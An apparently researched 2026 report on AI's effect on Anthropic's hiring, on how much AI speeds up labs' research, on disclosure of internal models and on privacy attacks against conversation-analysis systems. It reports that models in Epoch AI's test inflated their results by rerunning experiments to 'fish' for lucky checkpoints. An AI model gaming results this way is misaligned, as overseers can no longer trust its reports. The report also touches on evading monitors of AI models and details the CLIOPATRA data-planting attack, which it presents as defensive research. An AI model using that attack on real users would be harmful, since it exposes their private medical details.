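Anthropic's staff also have a review problem. In interactive Claude sessions, the agent spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may matter less than the figure suggests, because an idle agent needs hardly any computing power and an engineer might sensibly leave several waiting while dealing with the most important one.

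The amount of text is a more serious difficulty. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure equals more than six million words. Much of that is code that automated tests can check, so nobody needs to read all of it, but an engineer responsible for that much output has to rely on tests, samples or other agents to find the mistakes.

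Employees have responded with what the report calls meta-work, which means writing standing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them, or setting one agent to review another. Meta-work rose from about 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures come from a classifier applied to 2,000 one-line session summaries, a large enough sample that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

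The 22% is a share of sessions, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, describes it as a share of employees' time. If someone spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week in equally long sessions with Claude, 22% of those sessions would take 2.2 hours, or 5.5% of the week.

The median employee's meeting time also rose by 20% in a year. The company's growth and its hiring of more non-technical staff explain part of this, but meetings also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which takes more discussion. A company that triples in size would probably need more meetings anyway, and the calendars don't show what people talked about.

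Some jobs have changed altogether. One design team used to write short texts for Anthropic's products, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026, the team built a system for agents to write them and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely in 2026 than in 2025 to change department in a given month. Such moves are easier to arrange in a company with many vacancies than in one that isn't growing.

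### What employees expect by 2030

On the same day as the workforce study, Anthropic published a comparison of its employees' expectations with those of the US public. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked both groups mostly the same questions in August. They surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), another Korean summary.

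| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

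The employees and the US adults had similar views of what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theory of the economy. When they put the answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's answers implied 17.1%. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual growth rate of the US economy.

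Employees see new models first, so they may know something the public doesn't. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to apply to an AI lab, and many of Anthropic's staff own shares in it. The questions about people's own jobs also compare different kinds of work, since a programmer can expect AI to take over more tasks than a nurse does without being more optimistic about AI. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't have that problem, and employees' and the public's answers to it differed by 52 percentage points.

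These expectations may affect hiring. A company often hires a junior engineer partly for the work they will be able to do in three years. A manager who expects AI to do most of that work by then has a reason not to hire, even if today's agents can't replace a junior. Part of the decline at Anthropic could therefore be due to confidence in future models, and companies with less confidence in them wouldn't cut hiring for the same reason.

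### Is Anthropic a leading indicator?

Wilmers and colleagues argue that Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" for the wider economy because it has organised its work so thoroughly around AI. Its staff use the newest models and know how to get the most out of them. On this argument, other companies will find the same savings and make similar choices as they catch up. Jack Clark, who leads The Anthropic Institute, expects this too. The Decoder reported his view that companies now want "senior intuition" because Claude can do the work that an experienced researcher once needed a large team to do.

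Anthropic is far from typical. Bick and colleagues describe AI use among US workers as widespread but shallow, since in most occupations and for most tasks fewer than half of workers use it. Anthropic's data could still be a leading indicator, which by definition is ahead of the rest. The more serious doubt is whether other employers are on the same path. Much of Anthropic's work is writing software, which automated tests can check. A hospital or a building firm could buy the same models and still have far less work to hand over to them.

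For *Working with AI* (November 2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, three of the four economists behind the workforce study, interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. This fits the pattern at Anthropic and the payroll records in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. But interviews with Claude's customers can't show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

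The economist Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago points to evidence against the idea that AI is replacing entry-level workers. A study of more than 21,000 US firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs found that at the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But growing firms may have more money for both AI and recruits. The result is also compatible with Anthropic's, because the number of juniors on Anthropic's technical staff has probably grown even as their share fell. And the firms' data end in early 2026, when Anthropic's teams were only starting to discuss hiring fewer juniors.

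McCrory wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the US labour market (Fortune, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June. If Anthropic is a leading indicator, its pattern should appear later in other companies that adopt agents as heavily, first in software and then elsewhere. The pattern would be visible in payroll records, which don't depend on Anthropic's reports about itself.

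Anthropic also sells the product whose effects it is measuring. According to Bot Mutiny, outside researchers questioned the workforce report's motives and framing in the Guardian on October 23, 2026, when Anthropic was expected to list its shares as soon as November. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had raised a similar concern about an earlier study, noting that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. A report that agents do the work of junior engineers may alarm the public, but it could also appeal to employers deciding whether to buy agents.

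That interest matters more for what the report emphasises, such as agent hours rather than finished products, or the share of juniors rather than their number, than for whether its figures are correct. The report also includes several cautions that weaken its own case. Anthropic released charts and totals without the underlying data, so outsiders can't try other measures or redo the comparison of engineers.

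Not every company could copy Anthropic, which can fill its senior posts with people who learned the job elsewhere, often as juniors. Hochstein points out that if the whole industry stopped hiring juniors, it would eventually run out of senior engineers. Companies might then start training juniors again, or AI might be able to do the senior work by then. Anthropic's measures for staff include share ownership, an early warning system for jobs at risk, and transfers to other teams. The report acknowledges that none of these directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

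## How much AI speeds up a lab's own research

AI labs now use their models to help develop the next ones. If each model helps a lab finish its successor sooner, AI could improve faster than anyone has planned for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities might then arrive before the defences against them, and that laws and worker retraining may not keep up. The size of this speedup is the internal figure that matters most to people outside the labs, but they may learn it only after the fact. On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had nearly four months earlier, on July 15, was low, but they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

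### What each measure captures

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to collect. The figure for Claude's share of merged code is more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure how much of the typing AI now does, but not how much more work engineers get done.

The amount of code engineers produce can overstate how much AI speeds up their work, because when code takes less effort to write, people write code that wasn't worth the effort before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed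 four years. But Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on those fixes, so Claude didn't save it four years of work. In a research note, METR concludes from the eightfold figure that researchers' productivity has plausibly more than doubled.

Labs can also survey their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this answer would mean Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all its AI tools but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.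 Redwood, an AI safety organisation, considers that very unlikely. An experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would be better evidence, but METR (2026) says it is very difficult to run one that gives an accurate estimate.

The time saved on a single task is easier to measure. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test is good for comparing models because the task stays the same. However, Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against expecting real training runs to speed up as much.

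OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, as much as many salaries. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The data leave out some agent use, and OpenAI counts project managers and support staff as "researchers". Like Anthropic's agent hours, the ratio of agent days to human days measures effort rather than results.

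The number of experiments comes closer to measuring research output. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any other month since the company started counting in January 2025. More people were using agents by then, but OpenAI also had much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments even without them.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by stage of AI research, using a list of more than sixty tasks from the research group Epoch AI. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successes. These results are more useful than the figure of $7,000 a day because they show which parts of research still depend on people.

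### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose coding takes up 40% of research time and AI makes it five times faster. The coding now takes 8% of the original time, and everything else still takes 60%. The same research takes 68% as long, so the whole speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5 times. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

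This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a faster component would speed up a computer. The table shows the result for different shares of the work.

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |

If coding was 40% of the work, even instant coding would make research only 1.7 times as fast. The staff estimate of four times can be right only if AI speeds up at least three quarters of the work. At Anthropic, human review has already become the next bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai.

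The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same things in the same proportions. In practice, they may run ten quick experiments instead of carefully planning one, or reach a project's goal by a different route. Faster research also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI doesn't directly give a lab more chips or data, and that the easiest ideas get found first. To double the rate of progress, AI must therefore make research work go far more than twice as fast. If progress grew with the square root of research work, for example, the work would have to go four times as fast.

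It is unclear how soon such limits will matter. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* responds to this kind of argument that some bottlenecks go unrecognised because they aren't slowing research yet. Computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments could be two such bottlenecks.

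### Twice as fast as what?

The most direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve, as METR did for Anthropic in its November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results. METR used an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

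When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, but the opening of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this qualification.

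An index of this kind reflects every cause of improvement, including bigger computers and more staff. To isolate the effect of better methods, researchers would have to measure how much less computing a lab needs to reach the same score as before. Even that measurement would not separate the ideas people had on their own from those they had with AI's help. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

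That guess affects what "twice as fast" means. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2. Anthropic could then truthfully say either that it is improving its models twice as fast as in the past, or that it is improving them about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. It said it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy for its models (Benzinga, 2026). The version that METR was allowed to read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure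 above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That number fits the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", but most readers would have imagined a lower one.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to a twofold speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own work is a plausible reason for the speedup. In November, Anthropic told investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

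### Tests of AI working alone

Outsiders can't measure a lab's research, but they can test public models on research problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, and a strong existing method to improve on. They had no internet access and had not seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

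By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. That figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared after equal training time and the parts that went against the task's intent were removed. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and Fable 5 described some repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A lab whose agents did this would run many more experiments without learning anything from the extra ones, and people would have to spend time checking the results.

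Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably knew the human method from their training data and still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. But one problem isn't enough to tell how often models would succeed at others. The result also doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because Epoch AI tested whether a model could do a whole project without help, while at Anthropic and OpenAI people choose the direction and correct the agents along the way. Agents used this way may save researchers weeks of debugging even if they can't invent a training method.

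Agents have done much better when they only had to raise a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, whereas the agents in Epoch AI's test had to match a finished research paper. METR has noted that most benchmarks for AI research have either no human results for comparison or only results from 8 or 40 hours of work.

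The choice of test cases can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what to do next, without showing it what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. For 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results, but a reader who saw only the 64% might conclude that Claude has better research judgement than the staff.

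### What labs could disclose about internal models

Outsiders can rarely compare labs' measures because each lab chooses its own. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a common list of questions. The list covers every model that a lab uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or producing training data, including models the public can also use. A list limited to unreleased models would leave out a released model that was helping to build its successor.

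The questions about capabilities cover how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests relevant to AI research, and what share of the lab's internal AI use they account for. The answers would let outsiders notice a jump in ability before a product was released. They could also reveal a new training run to competitors, or prompt other labs to put more computing into their own research to keep up. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors about new models first and the public after a short delay, and publishing only summaries of how the lab divides its computing.

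A lab's usage data would cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the lab's training process a human expert reviews. This information helps outsiders judge how serious an accident could be, because a mistake matters more if the model is writing training data for its successor than if it is fixing a web page. Labs may worry about exposing their working methods, or about criticism if people review very little. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish a general description and give the details to a trusted evaluator. They admit that a regulator might still dislike what it learns, but finding problems early is a good reason for disclosure.

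Safety mitigations include systems that monitor internal models and tests of whether a model can get round them. Outside experts can find weaknesses the lab has missed, as one METR researcher did after three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. But a detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker, or a model with harmful aims, avoid it. The paper therefore proposes that a lab share specific safeguards through secure channels, though it can usually describe in public the training that shapes a model's behaviour.

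The governance questions cover who may use the models, what uses the lab forbids, and how it responds to incidents. The answers could show outsiders whether a handful of people control a very powerful system. Publishing them has risks, because a lab that has to publish its failings may stop looking for them, or may point to a competitor with weaker rules to excuse its own. Charnock and colleagues recommend public summaries and confidential reviews. Confidentiality makes labs more willing to cooperate, but it removes some of the public pressure that the paper relies on elsewhere to improve their behaviour.

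They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a lab's use of its models changes significantly. For labs unwilling to answer everything, they prioritise four questions: how internal models' abilities differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, what worrying behaviour the lab watches for, and how much of the training process humans review. None of these would show how much AI is speeding up research. Chan and colleagues' list of 14 measures comes closer. It includes how researchers spend their time, how a lab divides its computing, and how much of its research budget goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff. They also want labs to measure separately how much AI speeds up safety research, because faster progress is more dangerous if safety falls behind.

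Reports of this kind are hard for outsiders to check. Charnock and colleagues think labs have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic when nobody outside a lab can see the data that would contradict a misleading record.

### Would the figures help competitors?

Labs object that research figures show competitors which directions work, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment. Competitors could use a list of the research tasks on which agents save the most time to decide where to invest, so the objection is much stronger for such a list than for a figure like "about twice as fast", which would be of little use to them.

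Readers can also use published percentages to work out figures a company hasn't disclosed. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. It reported that the computing used for one kind of training fell by a further 59.2% for Astra-class models in the following week and rose by 17.2% for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI didn't say how it had divided this computing between the two groups, but these figures imply that the other models had about 2.9 times as much as Astra-class models before these changes, which left Astra-class models with about a quarter of the total.

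Labs can protect some secrets by delaying publication. This works well for secrets that soon go out of date, such as the existence of a training run, but badly for data meant to give an early warning. If AI is improving at twice its former rate, a six-month delay hides as much progress as a year's delay used to.

Google gives less detail than Anthropic, which described its speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon says only that the model has not reached Google's critical levels for automating or accelerating AI research. That reveals almost nothing to competitors, but readers can't tell whether the model is far below those levels or just short of them. Labs could instead publish a range, such as a speed-up of between 1.5 and 2.5 times, which would tell readers more than either statement.

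The third option is to give exact figures in confidence to a government or an independent evaluator. California already requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect labs' figures and publish totals for the whole industry. With so few frontier labs, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the combined figure for the others. If three labs had an average speed-up of 2, a lab that knew its own was 1.5 could work out that the other two averaged 2.25, but not which of them was ahead or why.

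Publication can also attract investment. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. Investors may reward a lab for reporting a large speed-up, and that extra money puts pressure on other labs to go faster. A safety threshold gives the lab a reason to report a smaller speed-up. An evaluator with access to the data could check for both kinds of bias, whatever the lab published. OpenAI wants governments to require all labs to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, which would make it harder for labs to publish only when the figures suited them.

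## Protecting the people whose conversations are analysed

People whose conversations appear in a lab's statistics usually don't know that the lab sampled them. Labs protect them by removing identifying details, combining conversations into groups and reviewing the results before release. Outside auditors failed to identify anyone from the summaries that Anthropic published in August 2026, but other researchers defeated the same kind of safeguards in a laboratory copy of its system. An alternative called differential privacy mathematically limits what a release can reveal about one person, but makes the figures less detailed.

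### Why removing names is not enough

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a model can infer about people who never say who they are. They used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also gave their age, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the original collection contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits.

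The researchers had an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, remove messages in which people directly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then read the remaining messages and guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country. The researchers scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which combines precision (how many of the guesses of "Brazil" were right) with recall (how many of the Brazilians the model found):

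F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The table compares the model with two simpler methods.

| | Always guessing the most common answer | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Country was the easiest attribute for the model to infer, partly because Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese. The filter also didn't target place names or currencies, so some clues may have been direct. For most people whose gender or country the model inferred correctly, the first 5% of their messages was enough.

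Many of the model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, because it tended to assume that technical questions came from men. It didn't put any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. These errors protect some people's privacy a little, but a company that used such guesses to target job adverts would treat many women as men.

Someone's country, gender and age bracket don't identify them, but a few more details can. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. A postcode area with 8,000 residents would have about 4,000 of each gender. There are more than 29,000 possible dates of birth over 80 years, so most residents would share theirs with nobody of the same gender in the area.

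Krčo and colleagues tested 12 tools that remove identifying details from text. They wrote artificial texts about people based on US census records, ran the tools, and had a model try to recover the personal details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered something like an address, or a set of details that fewer than five people in the country share. On average, this happened to 44% of people when the details appeared in a standard form and to 69% when they appeared in an unusual one. The researchers chose people whose details were highly identifying, so the rates would be lower for ordinary conversations.

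Real interviews have also proved vulnerable to re-identification. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and had an AI agent search the web for that work. Li judged that the agent had found the right publication for six. Some of these publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

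Under European privacy law, data is pseudonymous if a company has removed names and other direct identifiers but people can still be identified from the rest. The law applies to pseudonymous data but not to truly anonymous data, which gives companies a good reason to describe their data as anonymous.

### How CLIOPATRA got past Anthropic's safeguards

Labs avoid much of this risk by publishing summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the protections in Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) as heuristic, including its minimum group sizes and the privacy rating. These protections may work well in practice, but nobody can prove how much private information the summaries reveal, and a new version of the model might follow its instructions less reliably.

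Several layers of privacy protection are safer than one if they fail independently. If each of three layers missed one leak in ten, only one leak in 1,000 would pass all three. But an attacker who understands the layers can look for a way to make them fail together, as Annamalai and colleagues did with CLIOPATRA.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, so no real user was at risk. They added an artificial medical conversation, containing the target's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, to 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and inserted crafted conversations into the data. The attacker then read the published summaries to find out which of 47 diseases the target had, and made no guess if the summaries didn't reveal it. The researchers repeated this for 100 targets and with four families of models.

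| Models used in the copy | Targets for whom the attacker made a guess | Guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The figure of up to 65% comes from a copy of the system running on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models that Anthropic never designed its instructions for. When the copy ran on Claude, which is closest to the real system, the attack worked on about one person in six. That is still far too many for a system meant to protect everyone, and the attacker could tell which guesses to trust.

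The attack worked less often in larger datasets. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy ran on Claude, the share of vulnerable targets fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The last figure is two of the 100 artificial patients. Studies of real use include even more conversations, and Annamalai and colleagues didn't test the attack on datasets that large.

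The privacy rating would not have stopped the leaks. The researchers gave the rating model 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it rejected none of them. It gave more than half the top mark, on the grounds that an age, a gender and a medical condition are too general to identify anyone. A colleague who already knows the person's age and one of their symptoms could still identify them from those details, even though a stranger could not.

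The method also worked outside medicine. In a second test with Claude, the attacker recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 programming conversations. This test was more artificial, because the targets' own messages asked for the key to appear exactly as written.

### What the Imperial College London audit tested

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack. By their account, the company replied promptly, questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice, and acknowledged the general risk. Anthropic said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter restrictions on who could use the system.

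Before Anthropic published the group summaries from its pilot in August 2026, it gave them to privacy specialists in the Imperial College London laboratory that built RAT-Bench. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if they needed it. They did not re-identify anyone. They linked one group to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated distinctive phrases from the software, but they couldn't connect the project to any particular user.

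The specialists worked from a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers a system has to withstand and what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic lists four kinds of harm in its version:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning such a fact about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
- exposing an organisation's private activities

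The attacker in the threat model is competent and motivated, knows how the system works, and can use the most capable AI models and anything on the public web. Narrowing a group down to 20 people, rather than one, could be enough for an attack to succeed if the group's conversations are about ending a relationship, but would matter much less if they are about swimming.

Anthropic considered the risk of planted conversations and decided it was not serious. It announces a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what the study would be about. The planted conversations would then have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic, end up in the right group, and pass automated and human review.

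Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000, and an attacker needs 50 planted conversations in the sample. The attacker would have to plant about 50,000, and the target's conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being sampled. So an attack on one chosen person would almost always fail, however well designed.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker. They point out that some malicious groups already have enormous numbers of conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's own reports on misuse. They also argue that opening the system to outside researchers creates a new kind of attacker, because a researcher or someone they know could know a study's design in advance. Anthropic's threat model includes a malicious researcher, but only one who tries to misuse the study's questions.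 It treats planted conversations as a separate problem and doesn't cover someone who does both.

Annamalai and colleagues have shown that the design can leak a person's medical history if the attacker's conversations and the target's are both in the data. They haven't shown that anyone could arrange this on the live service. In the audit, specialists tried for two weeks to identify users from one finished release and failed. They could not have detected a weakness to planted conversations, because they arrived after Anthropic had collected the data. Anthropic could test for that weakness by letting auditors plant conversations during a future study, with volunteers as the targets.

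In *Research highlight*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted sees the attack as another case of people overestimating improvised protections. Ted also suggested that Anthropic might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because it wasn't sharing the data publicly. The August release later weakened that part of the argument, but Ted's point that sampling provides some protection still holds.

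Annamalai and colleagues think that studies by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are open to similar attacks, but they tested none of those systems. OpenAI sorts conversations into fixed categories, which gives an attacker less information because a category name can't repeat details from a conversation. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers behind CLIOPATRA, works at Google and helped design URANIA, a rival system with a formal guarantee. Google therefore has an interest in the comparison, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

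### What differential privacy guarantees

Minimum group sizes can fail even without planted conversations. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which users' frustration was low in 70% and medium in 29%. A reader can work out that it was high in the one remaining conversation, even if the release omits that figure. Differential privacy prevents this exact subtraction by adding enough random noise to the results to limit how much any one record can affect them.

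Let M be a method of analysis, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make any result more likely by at most a factor of e^ε (ε is epsilon), apart from a small allowance δ, which many methods set to zero. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.04, the factor is about 1.04, so the results would look almost the same without the record. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 25 it is about 72 billion.

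Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a dataset includes a certain conversation. With δ = 0, a release with ε = 0.04 can raise that to 51% at most, and one with ε = 1 to 73%. With ε = 25, the limit is practically 100%. These limits apply whatever else the attacker knows and whichever conversations the attacker has planted. They don't prevent people from learning general facts. If a release shows that many students use a chatbot for essays, readers may suspect a particular student of doing so, whether or not that student's conversations were in the data.

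For a simple count, a lab can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors increasingly rare. The scale of the noise, which is also the average size of the error, is:

scale = the most that one person can change the count ÷ ε

Suppose 400 conversations are about bankruptcy and ε = 1. If each person contributes only one conversation, the noise scale is 1, and the published count will be within about 3 of the true one 95% of the time. If each person can contribute up to 20, the noise scale has to be 20, and the published count could easily be anywhere between 340 and 460.

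The lab could keep the noise scale at 1 and promise to protect each conversation rather than each person. But for someone with 20 conversations about bankruptcy, the guarantee would weaken to ε = 20, which allows their data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of nearly 500 million. The lab could also use only one conversation from each account, which would protect everyone equally but underestimate heavy users' share of use.

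The noise added by differential privacy doesn't grow with the dataset. An error of 60 is 15% of a count of 400 but only 0.15% of a count of 40,000. The noise therefore has little effect on the accuracy of figures for common uses in large countries, but makes figures for rare uses in small countries much less accurate.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee because their values of ε add up. If a lab publishes statistics every month at ε = 1 per person, someone who uses the chatbot all year has a total ε of 12.

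### What URANIA gives up for its guarantee

Noise is easy to add to a count but not to a written summary, so Liu and colleagues designed URANIA to turn conversations into counts first. It groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group. It also adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small.

Next, a model reads a sample of conversations from each group and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts and passes the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the summary without seeing any conversations. A crafted conversation can therefore add at most five keywords from the list to the counts, and the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any model following instructions.

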